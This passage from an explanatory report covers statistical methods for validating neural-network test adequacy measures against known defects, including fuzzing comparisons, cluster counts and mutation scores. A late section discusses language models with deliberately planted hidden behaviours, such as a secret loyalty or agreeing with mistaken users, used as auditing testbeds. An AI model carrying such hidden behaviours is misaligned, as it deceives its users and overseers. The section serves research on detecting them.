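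These oracle errors favour the side that makes more changes to each input. If every change has a 2% chance of altering the correct label, about 2% of inputs will have wrong labels after one change and about 10% after five. On 10,000 texts, the best guided run by Ren and colleagues had 456 more failures than the unguided run, so false failures in an extra 4.6% of the texts would be enough to explain its lead. Researchers can correct for this by having people relabel a random sample of failures from each side, then multiplying each side's total by the share that people confirm.

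### Repeated runs and duplicate failures

A generator's results depend on random choices, so a single run can make the worse generator look better. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports one AFL run on nm that found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run that found around 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Almost three fifths of the 32 fuzzing papers in the paper's survey appear to have compared single runs.

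With too few runs, either the new method or the random baseline can come out ahead by luck. In practice, this may favour the new method, since a researcher who tries several versions of it and runs the baseline once can easily pick a lucky version. Both need the same number of runs, with settings the researcher has chosen beforehand.

*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) lists the usual recommendations, which come from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. Researchers should run each fuzzer 30 times, for 24 hours each time, and apply a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the results. They should also report the effect size Â₁₂, which is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half.

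Suppose three guided runs find 5, 9 and 10 defects, and three unguided runs find 4, 6 and 9. The guided runs win six of the nine possible pairings and tie one, so Â₁₂ is 6.5/9, or 0.72. Three runs per side are too few to establish a difference, because even if every guided run beat every unguided one, the p-value of a two-sided test would be 0.1.

More runs won't make the comparison fair if the test method and the random baseline differ in how often they repeat the same failure. Fuzzing researchers often try to remove duplicates by grouping crashes according to the function calls that were active when the program crashed. In the experiment with the program cxxfilt, a single bug still produced about 46 different groups on average. About 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another, so counting each group as one bug could leave a bug out of the count.

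AFL's rule of thumb is to count crashes by their paths through the program. This may unfairly favor coverage-guided fuzzers, which are designed to look for new paths and would score higher for finding them. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats earlier advice to judge fuzzers by the bugs they find and not to rely on such rules or on coverage alone. For neural networks, cluster counts can reduce the problem, but they also have errors.

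A baseline also has to be up to date. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* used a version of AFL that already included some ideas from AFLFast, so an older version would probably have made AFLFast look better. The result also depended on the programs tested. AFLFast generally beat AFL on three tools for working with compiled code but had no significant advantage on two programs that process images and video.

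### Separating coverage from adversarial search

Many coverage-guided tools for neural networks also search directly for wrong answers, for example by following the network's gradients to find the change to an image most likely to alter its label. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that this search, rather than high coverage, probably explains the failures earlier papers reported.

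Their preliminary study found that when a criterion divides a network's behaviour finely, adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the resulting space, while natural inputs are sparse. A tool that searches for wrong answers could then find real failures wherever coverage led it, so those failures wouldn't show that coverage had helped.

Separating the two effects requires four runs with the same seeds, operators and budget. Two of them search for wrong answers and two make random changes, and in each pair one run uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep. The results might look like this, using invented numbers:

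| Type of search | Coverage feedback | Failing inputs | Known defects exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Off | 150 | 3 |
| Random changes | On | 160 | 4 |
| Search for wrong answers | Off | 800 | 3 |
| Search for wrong answers | On | 810 | 6 |

Coverage adds only ten failing inputs to either type of search, but a paper that compared only the last row with the first would report more than five times as many failures and might credit coverage for the increase. Coverage is still useful in this example because it doubles the number of defects that the search for wrong answers exposes. DeepXplore's designers hoped for this kind of benefit when they combined the two goals, but a count of failing inputs would not show it.

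The run without coverage should keep as many inputs as the guided run, but choose them at random. If the guided run keeps three of 50 changed images, for example, the control run keeps three random images from its own 50. Simply switching coverage off, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* did in some experiments using an AFL option, isn't quite enough. A tool that no longer keeps inputs for raising coverage may also stop making repeated changes to them, which brings back the difference in depth.

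FuzzInsight shows why the control matters. Vekariya and colleagues tested all 84 combinations of seven coverage criteria, three rules for choosing seeds and four image datasets, using coverage for guidance in every one. Retraining on the generated failures raised accuracy on other generated images by 78 percentage points on average, and the choice of criterion made only a modest difference. Comparing the criteria with one another can't show whether they all guide the search well or whether the fog, blur and other changes would produce nearly the same gain without guidance.

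Ren and colleagues included unguided runs, and they didn't add a search for wrong answers to either the guided or the unguided runs. The objection about adversarial search therefore doesn't apply to their results, but the differences in depth and time remain.

They also tested guidance on translation and summarisation, measuring how much the changes lowered the BLEU score, which reflects overlap with a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.1%, single criteria by 7.6% to 7.9%, and the three criteria together by 10.7%. A lower score may mean that the model made worse mistakes. It may also mean that repeated changes had altered the meaning of the input, so that a correct translation no longer matched the reference.

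## How to validate a measure against known defects

A researcher can check a measure on models with known defects by asking whether suites with higher scores expose more of them. Agreement on one set of defects could be luck or the result of tuning, so the check also needs defects that played no part in choosing the measure's settings. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Decide which testing goal the measure should serve.
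2. Collect known defects of several kinds and hold some kinds out.
3. Build many test suites at each of several sizes, using several methods.
4. Compute the measure for every suite without using the list of defects.
5. Record which defects each suite reveals.
6. Compare the two rankings among suites of the same size.
7. Test whether the measure predicts the held-out defects better than suite size and random selection do.
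8. Estimate how far the result depends on the particular defects, suites and training runs.

### Choosing the defects and building the suites

Validation starts with choosing a goal, in this case finding defects, because a measure can serve one goal well and another badly. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work had tested nine of their 15 selection methods on only one of three goals (finding defects, estimating accuracy and choosing training data) and none on all three. A researcher who tests a measure on all three and then picks a goal will often find one that the measure serves well.

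Suppose a researcher builds 20 known defects into the building classifier:

| Kind of defect | Example | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Some palaces carry the label "castle" | 4 | Choosing settings |
| Training mistakes | Training stops too early | 4 | Choosing settings |
| Shortcuts | The network relies on the sky | 4 | Choosing settings |
| Gaps in the data | The training set has no lighthouses | 4 | Held out |
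| Planted behaviours | A red flag turns any building into a palace | 4 | Held out |

Holding out whole kinds of defect is stricter than holding out single defects, since two defects of the same kind, such as two sets of wrong labels, may affect the network in much the same way. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment with both types of check. The researchers split 14,652 altered programs, 9,855 of them faulty, into 70% for training a diagnosis tool, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They used the test programs to check how the tool handles altered programs like those it learned from, and 52 faulty models from Stack Overflow and GitHub to check whether its ability carries over to real mistakes.

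The researcher might use each of five methods to build 20 suites of 100 inputs, 20 of 500 and 20 of 2,000, for a total of 300 suites. Random suites of one size tend to have similar scores, so some methods should produce unusual suites, such as near-copies of a few photographs. Several sizes are necessary because a measure can stop being informative as suites grow. Neuron coverage, for example, can't rank two suites that have both reached its maximum.

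The researcher then chooses the measure's settings using only the 12 defects in the first three rows, and computes all scores without consulting the list of defects. Otherwise, someone who knew about the sky could adjust the clustering radius until sunlit castles formed their own group. Mutation scores need extra care when the known defects are also mutants. If the same operators produced both the known defects and the mutants used for scoring, the researcher is partly comparing the measure with itself.

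To record which defects a suite reveals, the researcher can attribute each failure to the defect whose repair stops it, as with bugs in ordinary software. They retrain the network with one defect repaired at a time and look for inputs that fail before the repair and pass after it. If either of two defects is enough to make an input fail, repairing only one will not stop the failure, so the researcher also needs copies of the network that each contain only one defect.

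Retraining changes some answers by chance, so each version needs several training runs, as in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Suppose an input counts as detecting a defect only if it fails in all five runs with the defect and passes in all five without it. An input that the network gets right half the time will meet this rule by chance once in 1,024 tries. In a suite with 1,000 such inputs, an average of about one would wrongly count as detecting each defect. The researcher can measure this error rate by applying the rule to two groups of five networks that have the same defects.

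### Five suites of the same size

Here are invented results for five of the suites with 100 tests:

| Suite | Failing inputs | Clusters | Known defects revealed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 90 | 3 | 3 |

Kendall's rank correlation goes through every pair of suites and checks whether the measure puts them in the same order as the number of defects:

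τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Five suites make ten pairs. The failure count orders five pairs correctly and five incorrectly, so its correlation with defects is (5 − 5)/10 = 0. The cluster count orders nine pairs correctly and incorrectly ranks C above B, so its correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

A tester who can run only one of these suites and picks the one with the most failing inputs would use E, which reveals three defects. Picking a suite at random would reveal six on average, and choosing by clusters would reveal nine.

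However, five suites are too few to establish this. If clusters had nothing to do with defects, all 120 possible orders of the suites would be equally likely. Five of those orders match the defect ranking at least as well as the cluster-count ranking does, and another five disagree with it at least as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or about 0.08. Even a perfect match would give a p-value of 0.017. With ten independent suites, a correlation of 0.82 would have a p-value of about 0.0004.

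In this example, the whole advantage of cluster counts comes from suite E, which has many similar failures. Both measures rank A to D in the same order, and without E each would have a correlation of 0.67. Suites like E may be rare, or they may be common if testers select inputs by a score that favours one type of failure. The researcher should therefore report results for each method of building suites as well as the overall correlation.

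The same calculation has to be done separately at each suite size, because pooling the sizes would let suite size alone produce a correlation. In their study of the selection method CAFD, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compare methods separately at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 12% of the test set, which shows which method finds more clusters for the same number of labels. Validating a measure requires known defects instead of clusters, and many suites at each budget.

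### Predicting held-out defects

A high correlation with the first 12 defects may only show that the researcher chose settings that suit those defects. The researcher next predicts how many of the eight held-out defects each suite reveals, once from the suite's size alone and once from its size and score together. The researcher fits both predictions on some suites and compares their errors on others. If adding the score reduces the average error from 1.5 defects to 0.9, the measure adds useful information. If the error falls only to 1.45, the measure adds little beyond the number of tests.

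Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, handle size in a similar way for ordinary software, by treating it as a covariate whose effect a statistical model estimates alongside that of the measure. They also compare random suites with suites built for coverage or for killing mutants. Measures for AI models need the same comparison, because a score could rank suites correctly and still be a poor way to build them. Suites selected using the measure should reveal more held-out defects than random suites of the same size from the same pool.

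The result can also depend on which defects the researcher included. Suite D reveals 9 of 20, or 45%. If we treat the 20 as a random sample of the defects such a network might have, the 95% interval for the suite's fault-revealing power runs from about 23% to 67%. Building more suites doesn't narrow this interval, since they would all be tested on the same 20 defects.

A bootstrap can combine the sources of uncertainty. The researcher draws a new set of defects at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, does the same for the suites and the training runs, and recalculates the correlation. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a range for the correlation. If defects of the same kind behave alike, the researcher should draw whole kinds instead of single defects. With only five kinds the range will be wide, which is appropriate because five kinds are weak evidence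 of how the measure would perform on a new kind.

### Nested suites

Kim and colleagues propose a simpler test that needs no list of defects. The researcher builds a sequence of test suites, each adding new tests to the previous one. A later suite must reveal at least as many defects as an earlier one, so the order of the suites is certain, whereas Yuan and colleagues assumed their rankings. The researcher then measures how much a coverage criterion rises at each step, which Kim and colleagues call the criterion's sensitivity.

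This only works for a criterion that never falls when a suite gains tests, which rules out NLC. It can show which of the remaining criteria level off too soon. If coverage is the same for 100 tests as for 10,000, it can't help a tester decide whether to go beyond 100. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Humbatova and colleagues used sensitivity to compare tools for making mutants. DeepCrime's mutation score responded more strongly to changes in test set quality than DeepMutation++'s did.

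Sensitivity doesn't show whether a measure provides any information beyond suite size. Every step in the sequence also adds tests, so the number of tests would pass a sensitivity check perfectly.

A researcher can partly fix this by extending the same suite in two ways, as in this invented example:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Known defects revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suite | 100 | 40% | 3 |
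| With 100 near-copies added | 200 | 48% | 3 |
| With 100 new photographs added | 200 | 50% | 6 |

Coverage passes the nested test in both sequences because it rises in each. But adding near-copies raised it by eight percentage points without revealing a new defect, while adding new photographs raised it by only ten points and revealed three. Comparing the two suites of 200 shows that most of the increase came from adding tests of any kind. That comparison requires known defects, and the nested test was supposed to work without them.

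### Turning a score into an estimate of defects

Even a measure that ranks suites well doesn't tell a tester what share of the defects a suite will reveal. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, propose learning this relationship separately for each model before relying on it. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on its training set, group the images it gets wrong with the clustering method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, and treat each cluster as a defect. Then draw random subsets of the training set, 300 at each size, until their results range from almost none of the clusters to almost all of them. For each subset, calculate the measure and the share of clusters that it reaches.
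2. Fit several curves that predict this share from the measure, and keep the one that fits best. The options include a straight line, two simple curves and a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts the average share in each.
3. Calculate the measure for a new test set and read off the predicted share, with a 95% prediction interval. The test set needs no labels at this stage, so the tester can improve a weak one before paying anyone to label it.

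The researchers tried this on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using four measures. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to about 80% of the clusters for a clothing classifier but only 20% for a network that reads house numbers. Because the same score can correspond to such different percentages, it makes sense to fit the curve for each model and refit it whenever the model changes.

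On random subsets of the test images, predictions from the mutation score had the smallest errors:

| Measure | Average error in the predicted share | Actual share ÷ predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.09 | 0.95 to 1.23 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0.17 | 0.81 to 1.67 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.18 | 1.10 to 1.62 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | not reported | 1.48 to 8.32 |

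The errors are root mean squares, which give large mistakes extra weight, and the last column gives the slopes of the fitted lines. Correlation alone is a poor standard, as the bottom row shows. For the network with the slope of 8.32, the predicted and actual shares fitted a straight line closely (R² = 0.94), but the actual share was more than eight times the prediction.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report rank correlations of at least 0.98 between each of the four measures and the share of clusters reached in the training subsets. These correlations are weaker evidence for the measures than they appear, because the subsets had many different sizes and larger subsets reach more clusters regardless of the measure. None of the study's research questions covers how well the number of images alone would have predicted the same share.

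Predicting a subset's share of clusters from its size alone would probably have worked very well. With k clusters, the share that random subsets of the same size reach has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), which is 0.029 for the digit classifier (307 clusters) and 0.009 for ImageNet (3,118 clusters). Using the average share for each size as the prediction would therefore give typical errors no larger than these. The four measures did no better, with errors of 0.02 to 0.03 on the digits and 0.01 to 0.02 on ImageNet.

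The researchers also tried a mutation score that averages over the inputs, so it doesn't rise systematically as a suite grows. Its correlation with the share of clusters was below 0.1 for every model. They conclude that an average over inputs doesn't capture what the whole suite can do. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if suite size produced most of the other correlations.

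The results on test images are somewhat better evidence for the mutation score. Networks usually fail more often on test images than on training images, so a suite of 500 test images will tend to reach more clusters than a suite of 500 training images. Predictions from suite size alone would miss this difference, as would predictions from input distribution coverage, which ignores the network. The coverage predictions were too low for all eight models. The mutation score's predictions were closer, perhaps because the score depends on how the network responds to the new images. If so, the score would be useful for estimating how many clusters a suite reaches, but these results don't show that it can be used to tell which of two suites of the same size is better.

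Using clusters as the standard also hides defects that cause no failures in training. TEASMA finds the clusters in the training set and assigns every failing test image to the nearest one. In the building classifier, the sky shortcut causes no training failures, so it has no cluster. When the classifier mislabels sunlit castles in testing, TEASMA assigns those images to some other defect's cluster. The researchers assume that the training and test images have similar distributions, but the two differ wherever the training data has a gap.

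Abbasishahkoo and colleagues say that other ways of identifying faults could replace the clusters. For example, a tester could add known defects to copies of the model and fit the curve to the share of these defects that each subset reveals. The tester should then include subset size as a second predictor and check the curve on kinds of defect that were not used to fit it.

### What ADEPT makes easier

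Much of the work in a validation goes into getting the measures to run. ADEPT, a tool by Kao and colleagues, calculates several coverage criteria, a measure of coverage near the model's decision boundaries, and two types of mutation score with one command. Its settings are in a configuration file, so a researcher can settle them before looking at any defects and publish the file with the results.

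ADEPT also stores intermediate results for reuse, such as activations on the training data and collections of mutants. To score 300 suites, it can prepare these once and calculate each score from the stored copy. Its report for each run lists preparation time and scoring time separately, which helps with comparisons at equal compute.

Researchers who use ADEPT still have to supply the known defects and their repairs, build suites of equal size and compare the rankings themselves. For measures that need access to the model, ADEPT works only with networks built in Keras, one of several programming libraries for neural networks. Kao and colleagues describe the software but report no experiments, so their paper isn't evidence for any of the measures ADEPT includes.

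### Language models with planted behaviours

The procedure needs changes for a language model, because retraining it to repair one defect at a time would cost too much. The researcher can instead use models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and compare each with the original model. A suite is a fixed set of prompts. Its size should be the number of answers somebody has to judge, so a conversation with ten answers counts as ten.

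A judge model can act as the test oracle, but researchers should use separate judgements to count failing inputs and to record defects. To count failing inputs, the judge classifies each answer as acceptable or not, without any description of the planted defects. To record defects, it receives a description of the planted behaviour and classifies whether the answer shows it. If the same judgement served both purposes, the failure count would depend on the list of defects.

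Even a small error rate in the second judge can make the result unreliable. If it wrongly reports the behaviour in 1% of answers, a suite of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false report (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and almost any large suite would seem to reveal every behaviour. The researcher can measure the error rate by running the same prompts on the original model. Because language models tend to vary their answers, a prompt should count only if it brings out the behaviour repeatedly in the altered model and not in the original. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions.

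The 56 models share only 14 behaviours, so a bootstrap should resample whole behaviours. Treating the models as 56 separate defects would make the result look more certain than it is. The researcher should also hold out some behaviours and some ways of planting them. For example, they could choose the measure's settings on models that learned from documents and test it on models that learned from demonstrations, which Sheshadri and colleagues found harder to audit.

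Each of these models has only one planted behaviour, which makes them a poor test of failure counts. A failure count is misleading when one common defect produces most of the failures and hides the other defects, which can't happen with a single planted behaviour. A researcher would have to plant several behaviours in the same model. Some would have to appear on ordinary prompts, such as agreeing with mistaken users, and others only on certain subjects, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The researcher would also have to check that each behaviour still appears after all of them are planted, since training a model on one may weaken another.

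### Signs that a validation has failed

If the known defects are too easy, nearly every suite reveals nearly all of them. If all 300 suites reveal the same 17 of 20 defects, for example, the ranking depends on the other three, and adding suites won't help. Developers of mutation tools already filter out defects that are too easy. According to Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, DeepMutation++ discards a mutant if its accuracy is less than 90% of the original model's, or if it gets wrong more than 20% of the inputs that the original gets right. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also drop mutants that no training image can kill. Researchers who filter defects this way should use a separate set of inputs, because filtering with the suites under comparison could favour some of them.

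The way researchers create or identify defects can also favour one measure, for example when a score and the clusters used to represent defects both rely on VGG-16 features. Researchers can check for this by leaving out each kind of defect in turn and recalculating the correlation. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.1 without the mislabelled data, they can claim only that the measure helps to find mislabelled data.

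The most serious sign is a result that reverses on the held-out kinds. The defects in the five-suite example could divide like this, with the suites in order of their cluster counts:

| Suite | Clusters | Defects used for settings (of 12) | Held-out defects (of 8) | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

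The cluster count still correlates at 0.8 with all 20 defects, but at −0.8 with the held-out ones. Suite D looks best overall but reveals none of the gaps in the data or the planted behaviours. With only five suites, the reversal is as uncertain as the original correlation, so the researcher would need more suites to confirm it. Until then, a tester mainly worried about gaps and planted behaviours has no reason to prefer the suite with the most clusters.
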